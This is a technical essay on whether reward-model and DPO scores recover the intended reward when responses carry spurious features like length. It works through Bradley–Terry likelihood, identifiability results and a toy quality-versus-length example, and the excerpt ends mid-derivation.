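# Whether reward model and likelihood scores identify the intended target when models can fit spurious features

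## What do reward and likelihood scores measure, and what would it take for them to identify the intended target?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train reward models on human judgements because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Claude and other widely used assistants.

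The intended target is the reward the designers wanted the network to learn. A network can predict human judgements well without learning that reward, by relying on features that tend to accompany good responses, such as length or an agreeable tone. Whether a good score shows that training reached the intended target depends first on what the score measures.

### From preference pairs to a policy

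Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons are usually collected because people find them far easier to give than calibrated ratings. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded six to 36 pairs.

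To get from labels to numbers, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 0.4 means a 60% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%. This is a substantive assumption about people, because it requires that if they favour A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they favour A over C at 6 to 1. It also rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

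The likelihood of a reward model is the probability it assigns to the choices that people in fact made. Training looks for the parameters that make this probability as high as possible. In practice developers minimise the average of its negative logarithm, and for one pair, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, that is the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A model that scores both responses in a pair equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Engineers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. The loss depends only on differences between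 these numbers, so they have no natural zero. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that responses written by its contractors averaged zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways developers use the finished reward model. They can sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or they can train the language model, now called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. Training usually maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model. A small β lets the policy move far. Developers include the KL penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on.

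Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about the penalised objective: the policy π that maximises it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends on the prompt alone.

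When we compare two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels, so we can put the log-ratio directly into the logistic loss and train the language model on preference pairs as if it were a reward model. The language model's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref).

"Likelihood" can mean either the likelihood of the labels, which both methods maximise, or the probability that a language model assigns to a response. People also use the logarithm of that probability to score the response. The implicit reward is different from both likelihoods. A common phrase can have a high probability under π but an implicit reward near zero, because π_ref gave it the same high probability before training.

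### Spurious features and explaining away

An intended feature is a property of a response that determines its true quality, such as the correctness of a proof. A spurious feature is correlated with good responses in the training data but does not make them good. Length is a common example, because thorough answers tend to be long, but padding makes an answer longer without making it more thorough. Another is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a driving example in which the brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a human driver brakes. A system inferring the driver's goals from observation may attach reward to braking when the light is on, even though the light has nothing to do with why the driver brakes.

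Preference labels make it easy for a reward model to learn spurious features because a label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where checking whether an answer is correct takes symbolic work, while the amount of detail in a solution is easy to detect. If most winning solutions are detailed, the model can learn to give more weight to detail everywhere.

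Spurious features are harder to define precisely than the examples suggest. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) defines them by intervention, as features that can be changed without affecting human preferences when the causal features are held fixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an observational test, under which a feature is spurious if knowing it does not change the expected true reward once the prompt and all other listed features are known. This test needs no experiment, but its result depends on the choice of listed features and responses. For example, length can fail to count as spurious simply because it correlates with an unlisted merit, such as coverage of the question.

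It also matters whether annotators like the spurious feature. If they favour longer answers at equal quality, the labels depend on length, and a reward model that fits them perfectly reproduces that bias. Moya and colleagues acknowledge in prose that a spurious feature may sway annotators, though their formal assumption rules it out. The two cases need different remedies, because fitting may distinguish quality from length when the labels are sound but can't correct labels that don't reflect the intended target.

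That sorting is a form of explaining away. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes the general pattern, in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke another. Suppose a rater picked an answer that was both accurate and flattering. The more the flattery explains the choice, the less reason there is to credit the accuracy. The same thing happens to the weights in a fitted model, where the more one feature explains the labels, the less is left for a correlated feature to explain. This can help or hurt, depending on which feature gets the weight.

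### A small example

Suppose two responses to a prompt differ in quality by Δc and in length by Δs, each measured as the first response minus the second. Across many pairs, both differences have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. People choose by quality alone and prefer the first response with probability σ(0.4 · Δc). The model has one weight for each feature and predicts σ(θ_c · Δc + θ_s · Δs). The intended target is therefore θ_c = 0.4 and θ_s = 0.

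The same regression describes both an explicit reward model and DPO. If a DPO policy's probability for a response is proportional to exp(θ_c · c + θ_s · s), β = 1, and the reference model's weights are zero, then the difference in implicit reward between two responses is exactly θ_c · Δc + θ_s · Δs.

The simplest data that match this description have differences of only +1 or −1, and the better response is also the longer one in three quarters of the pairs. People pick the better response 60% of the time and the longer one 55% of the time, although nobody cares about length. (Moya and colleagues subtract the rejected response from the preferred one, which gives the same data a mean quality difference of about 0.2 and a mean length difference of about 0.1. The means are zero here only because of how the differences are defined.) The data show explaining away directly, because length has no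 effect on the choice among pairs with the same quality difference, so a model with the right weight on quality needs no weight on length. But if the length weight is fixed at 0.2, the best-fitting quality weight drops from 0.4 to about 0.3.

The table compares four settings of the weights. The loss is the average over unlimited data of this kind. The next two columns give the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, first with the correlation at 0.5 and then with it reversed to −0.5. The last column gives the score gap for a response that is one unit worse than its rival and four units longer, a combination that never occurs in training.

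| Weights (quality, length) | Expected loss | Right order, training mix | Right order, correlation reversed | Gap for a worse, much longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (0, 0) | 0.6931 | none (all tied) | none (all tied) | 0 |
| Length only (0, 0.2) | 0.6883 | 75% | 25% | +0.8 |
| Mixed (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6748 | 100% | 100% | +0.1 |
| Intended (0.4, 0) | 0.6735 | 100% | 100% | −0.4 |

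The losses are close because human choices in the example are noisy. Even the intended weights cannot achieve a loss below 0.6735, so whether a loss counts as low depends on the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows outside a toy example.

### Four claims that a good score might support

The weakest claim is that the model has low training error, meaning it reproduces the labels in its own training set. A large enough network can push its training loss far below 0.6735 by memorising each noisy label. The InstructGPT team ran into a version of this when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and the model overfit in a single pass. They fixed it by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

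Low error on fresh data of the same kind rules out memorisation. To measure it, developers set pairs aside before training; the InstructGPT team split its data by user, so that nobody supplied prompts for both training and testing. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the logistic loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between people's true choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the data. Pairs that never occur therefore have no effect on the loss. A held-out test also doesn't protect against a cue that really does predict the winner, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the surface cues that reward models pick up in this way. For example, the mixed weights in the table put a quarter of the total weight on length but raise the expected loss by only 0.0012 per pair. Across 1,000 fresh comparisons,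 that adds up, on average, to a likelihood ratio of between three and four to one in favour of the intended weights, which is weak evidence.

A stronger claim is that the score ranks responses correctly under distribution shift, when the data differ from the training data. The length-only model's accuracy falls from 75% to 25% when the correlation reverses. The mixed model is unaffected by that reversal but prefers the worse response when the length gap is wide enough. Robustness to one shift therefore does not guarantee robustness to another, so a claim of robustness has to specify the shift. Training a policy against the score also creates a shift, because the policy will produce whatever responses score well.

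Recovering the intended reward is a stronger requirement still, and it is possible only up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ by such a shift as equivalent, because they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Recovery also requires the right scale. Weights of (0.8, 0) rank every pair the same way as (0.4, 0), but Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by some factor has the same effect on the trained policy as dividing β by that factor. The policy trained on the doubled reward would therefore move further from the reference model. Scale doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

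### How a good score can mislead

Sometimes several rewards fit the data equally well. If the correlation in the example rises to 1, so that the better response is always longer by the same amount, then a weight of 0.4 on quality, a weight of 0.4 on length, and any split that adds up to 0.4 all give the same predictions and the same loss. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the likelihood in such cases as flat across the competing explanations. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind will change this. Statisticians call a reward identifiable when unlimited data would determine it, apart from differences that do not matter for the use at hand.

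The model may also be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the truth. If the example's model had only a word count and no measure of quality, the best-fitting length weight would be 0.2, and more data would only estimate that 0.2 more precisely. The assumption about people can also be wrong, if their preferences run in cycles or they attend to different things on different days. Pukdee and colleagues show that under misspecification, minimizing the logistic loss gives the closest available fit to people's choice probabilities. That fit can still be far from the intended target.

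Training can also stop at the wrong solution even when the data and the model allow the right one. The guarantees of Pukdee and colleagues apply to the parameters with the lowest loss overall, which an optimiser may not find. In the example, training from zero weights begins by raising the length weight half as fast as the quality weight, because longer responses win more often. If training stops there, the model predicts better than chance and relies on length. With two weights and a logistic loss, there is only one lowest point, so training for longer will reach it. A deep network may instead settle in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, and the loss curve will look as flat there as at the best solution.

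## Can unlimited data single out the intended reward?

Unlimited data can single out the intended reward if the Bradley–Terry model describes people correctly, their choices depend only on intended features, and no feature in the model is an exact combination of the others. As the number of preference pairs grows, the weights with the highest likelihood then approach the true ones, and the weights on spurious features approach zero. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the general principle that if some setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true distribution, maximising predictive accuracy recovers that setting in the limit, subject to some technical conditions.

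The example of quality and length shows why this works. In its simplest version, people pick the better response 60% of the time, or at log-odds of 0.4, whether that response is longer or shorter. The model's score gap in favour of the better response is θ_c + θ_s when that response is longer and θ_c − θ_s when it is shorter, so matching people's choices requires

θ_c + θ_s = 0.4 and θ_c − θ_s = 0.4.

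The only solution is 0.4 for quality and 0 for length. The correlation between the features determines how many pairs of each sort there are, but it doesn't appear in the equations. A correlation of 0.99 would therefore give the same answer, although finding it would take many more pairs.

The argument extends to any number of features. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, two sets of weights predict the same choice probabilities only if they give the same score gap on every pair. If no feature is an exact combination of the others, two different sets of weights must give different gaps on at least one pair. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that the expected loss is lowest when the model matches people's choice probabilities, so the true weights are the only minimum.

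### When the data leave a choice

At a correlation of 1, there are no pairs in which the better response is shorter, so the second equation disappears. The data then fix only the sum of the weights, so (0.4, 0), (0, 0.4) and even (−1, 1.4), which penalises quality, fit equally well. But for a response that is one unit worse and one unit longer than its rival, they give score gaps of −0.4, +0.4 and +2.4.

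The choice between these weights has to depend on something other than the data. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights would give each feature a weight of 0.2, and the worse, longer response would then get the same score as the better, shorter one. But a preference for small weights is unrelated to which feature people care about.

Exact correlations are rare in real data, but a neural network's reward can also change without affecting the likelihood wherever the data contain no examples. Suppose no training response is longer than 1,000 words, and a network fits the labels as well as possible. We can add to its reward any function of length that is zero up to 1,000 words. Every training response keeps its score, so the likelihood doesn't change, but a 2,000-word response might score five points higher. The two-weight model avoids this only because its reward must be linear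 in length, even beyond 1,000 words.

The data can also leave the relative rewards of observed responses undetermined. If raters only compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, a network can add any constant to the reward of every long answer without affecting the fit. The data can determine the relative reward levels of the two groups only if some chain of comparisons connects them.

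### What comparisons and demonstrations leave undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of several kinds. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward for each transition. The return of a path, or trajectory, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. A reward model for single answers is a special case, with the prompt as the state and the response as the only action. The setting also covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

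Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would generate exactly the same data. Skalse and colleagues call the reward partially identifiable when the data cannot distinguish it from other reward functions. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the indistinguishable functions lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policy.

Potential shaping changes a reward function by assigning an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. The one-step version is a shift that depends only on the prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues treat as irrelevant.

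The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution.

The table gives their results for unlimited data. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to returns. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory.

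| Data | What the data leave undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments much more | Not always |
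| Policy of a noisily optimal demonstrator | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. In the running example, the 60% frequency fixes the quality weight at 0.4. If people always picked the better response, any positive weight on quality would rank the pairs correctly, and the data would not show how much better one response was than another. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A developer who infers the size of a reward gap from choice frequencies therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people make errors.

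Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. If the first of the two equally likely outcomes in the earlier example becomes 90% likely, the three reward functions that all gave the action an expected reward of 5 now give it 9, 1 and 5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, a reward function equivalent to the true one in training under S′-redistribution can have any expected value in the new environment. The theorem depends on rewards that vary with the outcome. Even without such rewards, the learned reward in states that training never reached depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm.

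For a reward model that compares single responses, the harmful ambiguity is in how it scores responses that the data never covered. A policy may start to produce those responses when developers train it against the score.

### What people judge when they compare

These results for comparisons assume that people judge trajectories by their returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is often wrong. Raters usually see short segments, and the standard method assumes that they prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another might show a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the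 second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best decisions, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best decisions afterwards. In their model, the probability of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own.

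If people do choose this way, and the data cover every pair of segments of a given length, then any reward function with the lowest loss has the same optimal policies as the true one. Segments made up only of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the ranking can be used to identify the optimal actions, whether or not the choices are noisy.

Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on partial return can fail to reveal the optimal policies in three settings:

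- **Noiseless choices.** Consider a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, and a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases people rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so their comparisons of outcomes can't show which action is better.
- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the preference stays the same. The best policy may not. A reward of −1 per step makes an agent hurry to the exit, while +1 per step makes it avoid the exit altogether.
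- **Segments of one step.** The discount factor has no effect on the partial return of a single step, so these comparisons cannot reveal how much later rewards should count.

The case of early endings is consistent with the table, where noisy comparisons of fragments determine every possible transition's reward, because the two results use different data. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, so a constant added to every step's reward cancels out, whereas Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty fragment.

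Knox and colleagues point out that one-step segments are the usual choice for language models. The discount factor doesn't matter if an answer ends the exchange. In a long conversation, however, it matters whether the rater judged the answer by itself or also considered where it would lead.

To find out which model describes people better, the team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each road surface had a small cost. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. With the true rewards known and only their scale fitted, the loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

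The difference mattered less with more data. With about 180 preferences or more, the rewards learned using both models led to near-optimal policies. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the team had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, the partial return model's policies did worse than random movement. However, the comparison used one small game, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder when they judge an unfamiliar proof or a long program.

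### Separating what people want from how they choose

Knox and colleagues could compare two models of human choice because they knew the reward. Developers normally know neither the reward nor how people turn it into choices, and many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour.

Suppose that raters in the running example pick the better response 60% of the time when it is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter. The two equations become θ_c + θ_s = 0.4 and θ_c − θ_s = 0.2, which gives weights of 0.3 for quality and 0.1 for length. These are the mixed weights from the earlier table, and here they reproduce the choice frequencies perfectly.

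One explanation is that the raters value both quality and length. Another is that they value quality alone but sometimes overlook the merits of a short answer. A third, absurd explanation is that they dislike both features and reliably choose against their own wishes. The correct weight on length is 0.1 under the first explanation, zero under the second and −0.1 under the third. More labels would give more precise estimates of the 60% and 55%, but they couldn't distinguish the explanations, because all three predict those numbers.

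Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They pair a reward function with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes any biases or mistakes. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For instance, a planner that ignores rewards and lists what the person does will fit the person's behaviour when paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

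Simplicity doesn't rule out the true pair, but it gives no reason to prefer it to these pairs, even if they seem contrived. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result that a learner which prefers jointly simple pairs will always face degenerate solutions. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the true pair's description. The planner that ignores rewards needs only a description of the behaviour. The true pair can't be much shorter than that, because running it produces the behaviour, and it may well be longer, because it also has to separate what the person wants from the person's mistakes.

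Choosing between explanations that fit the observed behaviour equally well requires something beyond that behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more. This assumption excludes the absurd explanation in the example, but it also excludes the explanation in which raters overlook short answers, which could well be true.

Another way is to observe people when their goals are known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act nearly optimally given their possibly wrong beliefs about how the world works. They first watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and estimate the beliefs that best explain the actions. They then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

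The known tasks need to have different goals. With only one task, the method can explain any action as the result of a belief that every move leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out that explanation. In simulations with a user who had false beliefs, standard IRL learned the wrong reward, while the version with estimated beliefs learned an accurate one. In Reddy and colleagues' study of 12 people playing the video game Lunar Lander, the estimated beliefs also explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The method could in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the right beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

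Skalse and Abate describe other attempts to improve the model of human behavior. Some researchers add findings from psychology, such as aversion to risk or a tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. All these approaches narrow the set of possible rewards by adding assumptions or a new kind of data, so the inferred reward is only as reliable as those additions.

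### Good predictions from a wrong model of people

Steinhardt explains why accurate predictions are only weak evidence that an imperfect model of people has the right reward. Training compares predictions with something observed, such as which response a rater chose. The reward is a latent variable, meaning that it appears in the model but nobody observes it, so a model can predict the choices well and still be wrong about the reward.

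Steinhardt's example is a shop that sells drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the records don't include the temperature. He lists what a model of customers' preferences might do without it, and invented numbers can illustrate the effects. Suppose that half of all days are warm and that customers choose a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cool days. The true utility of a cold drink minus that of a hot one, measured in log-odds, is then +2.2 on warm days and −1.4 on cool days.

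Customers choose cold drinks 55% of the time overall, so a model with no information about the day estimates a utility difference of 0.2. Customers would appear nearly indifferent, although they have a strong preference on any given day. Steinhardt describes this effect as moving the utilities closer together.

Now suppose the records also show whether the shop's fan was on, and that it was on for 80% of warm days and 20% of cool ones. Customers then choose a cold drink 76% of the time when the fan is on and 34% of the time when it is off. The model reproduces both figures by giving the fan a weight of 1.8, and its loss on new purchases falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Its predictions improve because it has learned, falsely, that the fan makes customers want cold drinks. Turning on the fan on a cool day would not increase cold drink sales.

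More records wouldn't correct the weight on the fan, so this is not overfitting. Steinhardt makes the same distinction with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. If the true relationship is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 for data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a slope of −1 for data spread evenly between −1 and 0, but neither line describes the curve.

One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a line to a parabola, but would try other models until one fitted. This is a good reply for the parabola, where the errors show a clear pattern. It is less convincing for the drinks, because the model with the fan already matches the recorded choice frequencies exactly, so the learner would have no reason from those frequencies to look for a missing variable.

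Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones where somebody intervenes. In the drinks example, the shopkeeper could switch the fan on and off at random, and the weight of 1.8 would soon give wrong predictions. Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since the data rarely show what would have happened in other situations.

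### How much error in the model of people is tolerable?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters which errors do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify such errors for three common models of a demonstrator. They call a model robust to an error if a learner that relies on the model still recovers an equivalent reward from unlimited data from a demonstrator who departs from the model in that way. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order.

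The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. It recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. But if the ranking of all policies must be correct, it is robust only to a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is. The third model assumes that people balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied. Under the same stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong estimate of that balance.

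The running example shows a similar difference between random errors and errors that depend on length. If raters choose at random one time in ten and otherwise behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they pick the better response about 59% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. The fitted weights are 0.36 and 0, so the scale is slightly off but length still gets no weight. The raters who overlook short answers distort the fit more, because their errors produce a length weight of 0.1.

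None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2022) noted that this result required exact equivalence, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced exact equivalence with a distance between rewards and found no such guarantee. The distance runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

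Potential shaping explains how a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. A learner that assumes a discount factor γ₁ cannot detect whether γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has been added to the reward. If the person's real discount factor is γ₂, that addition is equivalent to a bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for entering state s′. If γ₁ exceeds γ₂ by 0.01, and Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, the learned reward may contain a bonus of 10 for entering that state, which the learner cannot detect from the demonstrations.

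Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect, because very different rewards can produce almost identical choices. With a quality weight of 0.01, people pick the better response 50.25% of the time, and with a weight of −0.01 they pick it 49.75% of the time. These rewards are opposites, but only a very precise measurement could tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a good answer under such small errors, unless the set of possible rewards is restricted.

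These are worst-case results, and they don't show that a typical learner will choose a reward with an enormous hidden bonus. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out some rewards in advance could remove the bad cases, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true reward. Some evidence also suggests that better models of people help in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

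## Does more correctly labelled data remove the weight on spurious features?

More correctly labelled data removes the weight on a spurious feature only if that feature adds nothing to the prediction once the model has made full use of the intended features. The Bradley–Terry raters of the previous section, who judge by quality alone, meet this condition as long as the model can see quality exactly. Moya and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, say their work suggests that preference training makes a model care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. They add that this happens even when no label is wrong and the data are unlimited. (Tie training, their remedy, adds pairs of equally good responses to the data.)

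These conclusions can't both hold for the same data. To see which data each one covers, we can start with what maximum likelihood converges to in general, then work through the equation behind the pessimistic result.

### What a wrong model converges to

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) found that the maximum likelihood estimate has a well-defined limit as the data grow, even when the model cannot represent the truth. That limit may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted to know. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) identify the limit as the parameter whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. This best-fitting parameter is the true parameter if the model is correct, and statisticians call it pseudo-true if the model is wrong.

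The Stanford notes use the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, as an example. Its best-fitting rate is one divided by the average wait, whatever the true distribution. If waits are actually spread evenly between zero and two minutes, the average is one minute, so the estimated rate approaches 1. The fitted model then gives a 14% chance of waiting longer than two minutes, which never happens. More data only brings the estimate closer to 1.

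The margin of error also shrinks around this limit, so a narrow margin doesn't show that the estimate is near the truth. The usual formula for the margin can be wrong too. In the waiting example, it gives a standard error of 1/√n for n observations, but the correct figure is about 0.58/√n. White warned that standard statistical tests are invalid for misspecified models and proposed versions that remain valid.

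### An equation for the best-fitting weights

Moya and colleagues study DPO policies of the same form as the one in the running example, but with any number of features. Let Δφ be the list of the preferred response's features minus those of the rejected one, and let θ be the list of weights, measured as the change from the reference model's. The logistic loss on one pair is then −log σ(βθ · Δφ), and its gradient is

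−β (1 − σ(βθ · Δφ)) Δφ.

The factor 1 − σ(βθ · Δφ) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, so training adjusts the weights most on pairs the model gets wrong.

At the best-fitting weights the average gradient is zero. The logistic function usually prevents an exact formula for them, so Moya and colleagues assume that score gaps are small and replace σ(z) with ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The average gradient then becomes

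−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ,

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. It equals zero when

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

The vector μ gives the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones in each feature, and Σ describes how the features vary together. In the running example, preferred responses lead by about 0.2 in quality and 0.1 in length, the correlation is 0.5 and β is 1. The equation becomes

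θ_c + 0.5 θ_s = 0.4 and 0.5 θ_c + θ_s = 0.2.

Its solution is 0.4 for quality and 0 for length, which are the intended weights.

### Why the two channels cancel

Theorem 4.1 of Moya and colleagues names two channels through which a spurious feature can gain weight. Mean spurious bias is the average lead of preferred responses in that feature. Correlation leakage comes from the feature's correlation with an intended one. In the running example, solving the two equations for any average leads μ_c and μ_s gives

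θ_s = (8/3) μ_s − (4/3) μ_c.

The mean bias (the term in μ_s) contributes +0.27 and the leakage (the term in μ_c) contributes −0.27, so they cancel exactly.

Under the theorem, if either the mean bias or the correlation is present, the best-fitting spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is nonzero for all combinations of μ and Σ outside a set of measure zero. The proof sets aside exact cancellation because it would have probability zero if μ and Σ were chosen independently at random.

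In preference data, however, μ and Σ are related. If raters judge by quality alone, preferred responses are longer only because better responses tend to be longer. When preferred responses lead by 0.2 in quality, they lead by 0.1 in length if the correlation is 0.5 and by 0.18 if it is 0.9. The length weight is zero in both cases. This cancellation results from how the raters choose, and it happens whenever the average length difference is proportional to the quality difference. If the relationship is curved, the approximate equation can leave a small length weight, but the exact logistic loss does not, provided that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

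Moya and colleagues formally assume that raters ignore spurious features, but such raters produce exactly the data that the word "generically" excludes from the theorem. The theorem is correct as a statement about arbitrary values of μ and Σ, but it doesn't show that correct labels from these raters leave weight on length.

Leakage without mean bias is also less worrying than it sounds. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, the equation gives weights of 0.53 on quality and −0.27 on length. This happens only if raters dislike length, picking the better response about 57% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, so the model has correctly learned their preference.

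### Two ways to break the cancellation

The cancellation fails if length predicts the label beyond what quality predicts. Suppose preferred responses lead by an average of 0.15 in length instead of 0.1, and still lead by 0.2 in quality. This happens when raters pick the better response 62% of the time when it is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter. The weights become 0.333 for quality and 0.133 for length. Solving the logistic problem exactly gives almost the same weights, 0.338 and 0.137.

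The raters may like long answers, or length may correlate with a good quality that the model has no feature for. In the second case, the model could still put weight on length even with unlimited data and correct labels.

The cancellation also fails if the model sees quality imperfectly. Suppose that the raters again judge by true quality alone, but the model observes each quality difference with an independent random error of variance 1. The average leads are still 0.2 and 0.1, because the error averages out, but the measured quality difference now has a variance of 2. The equations become

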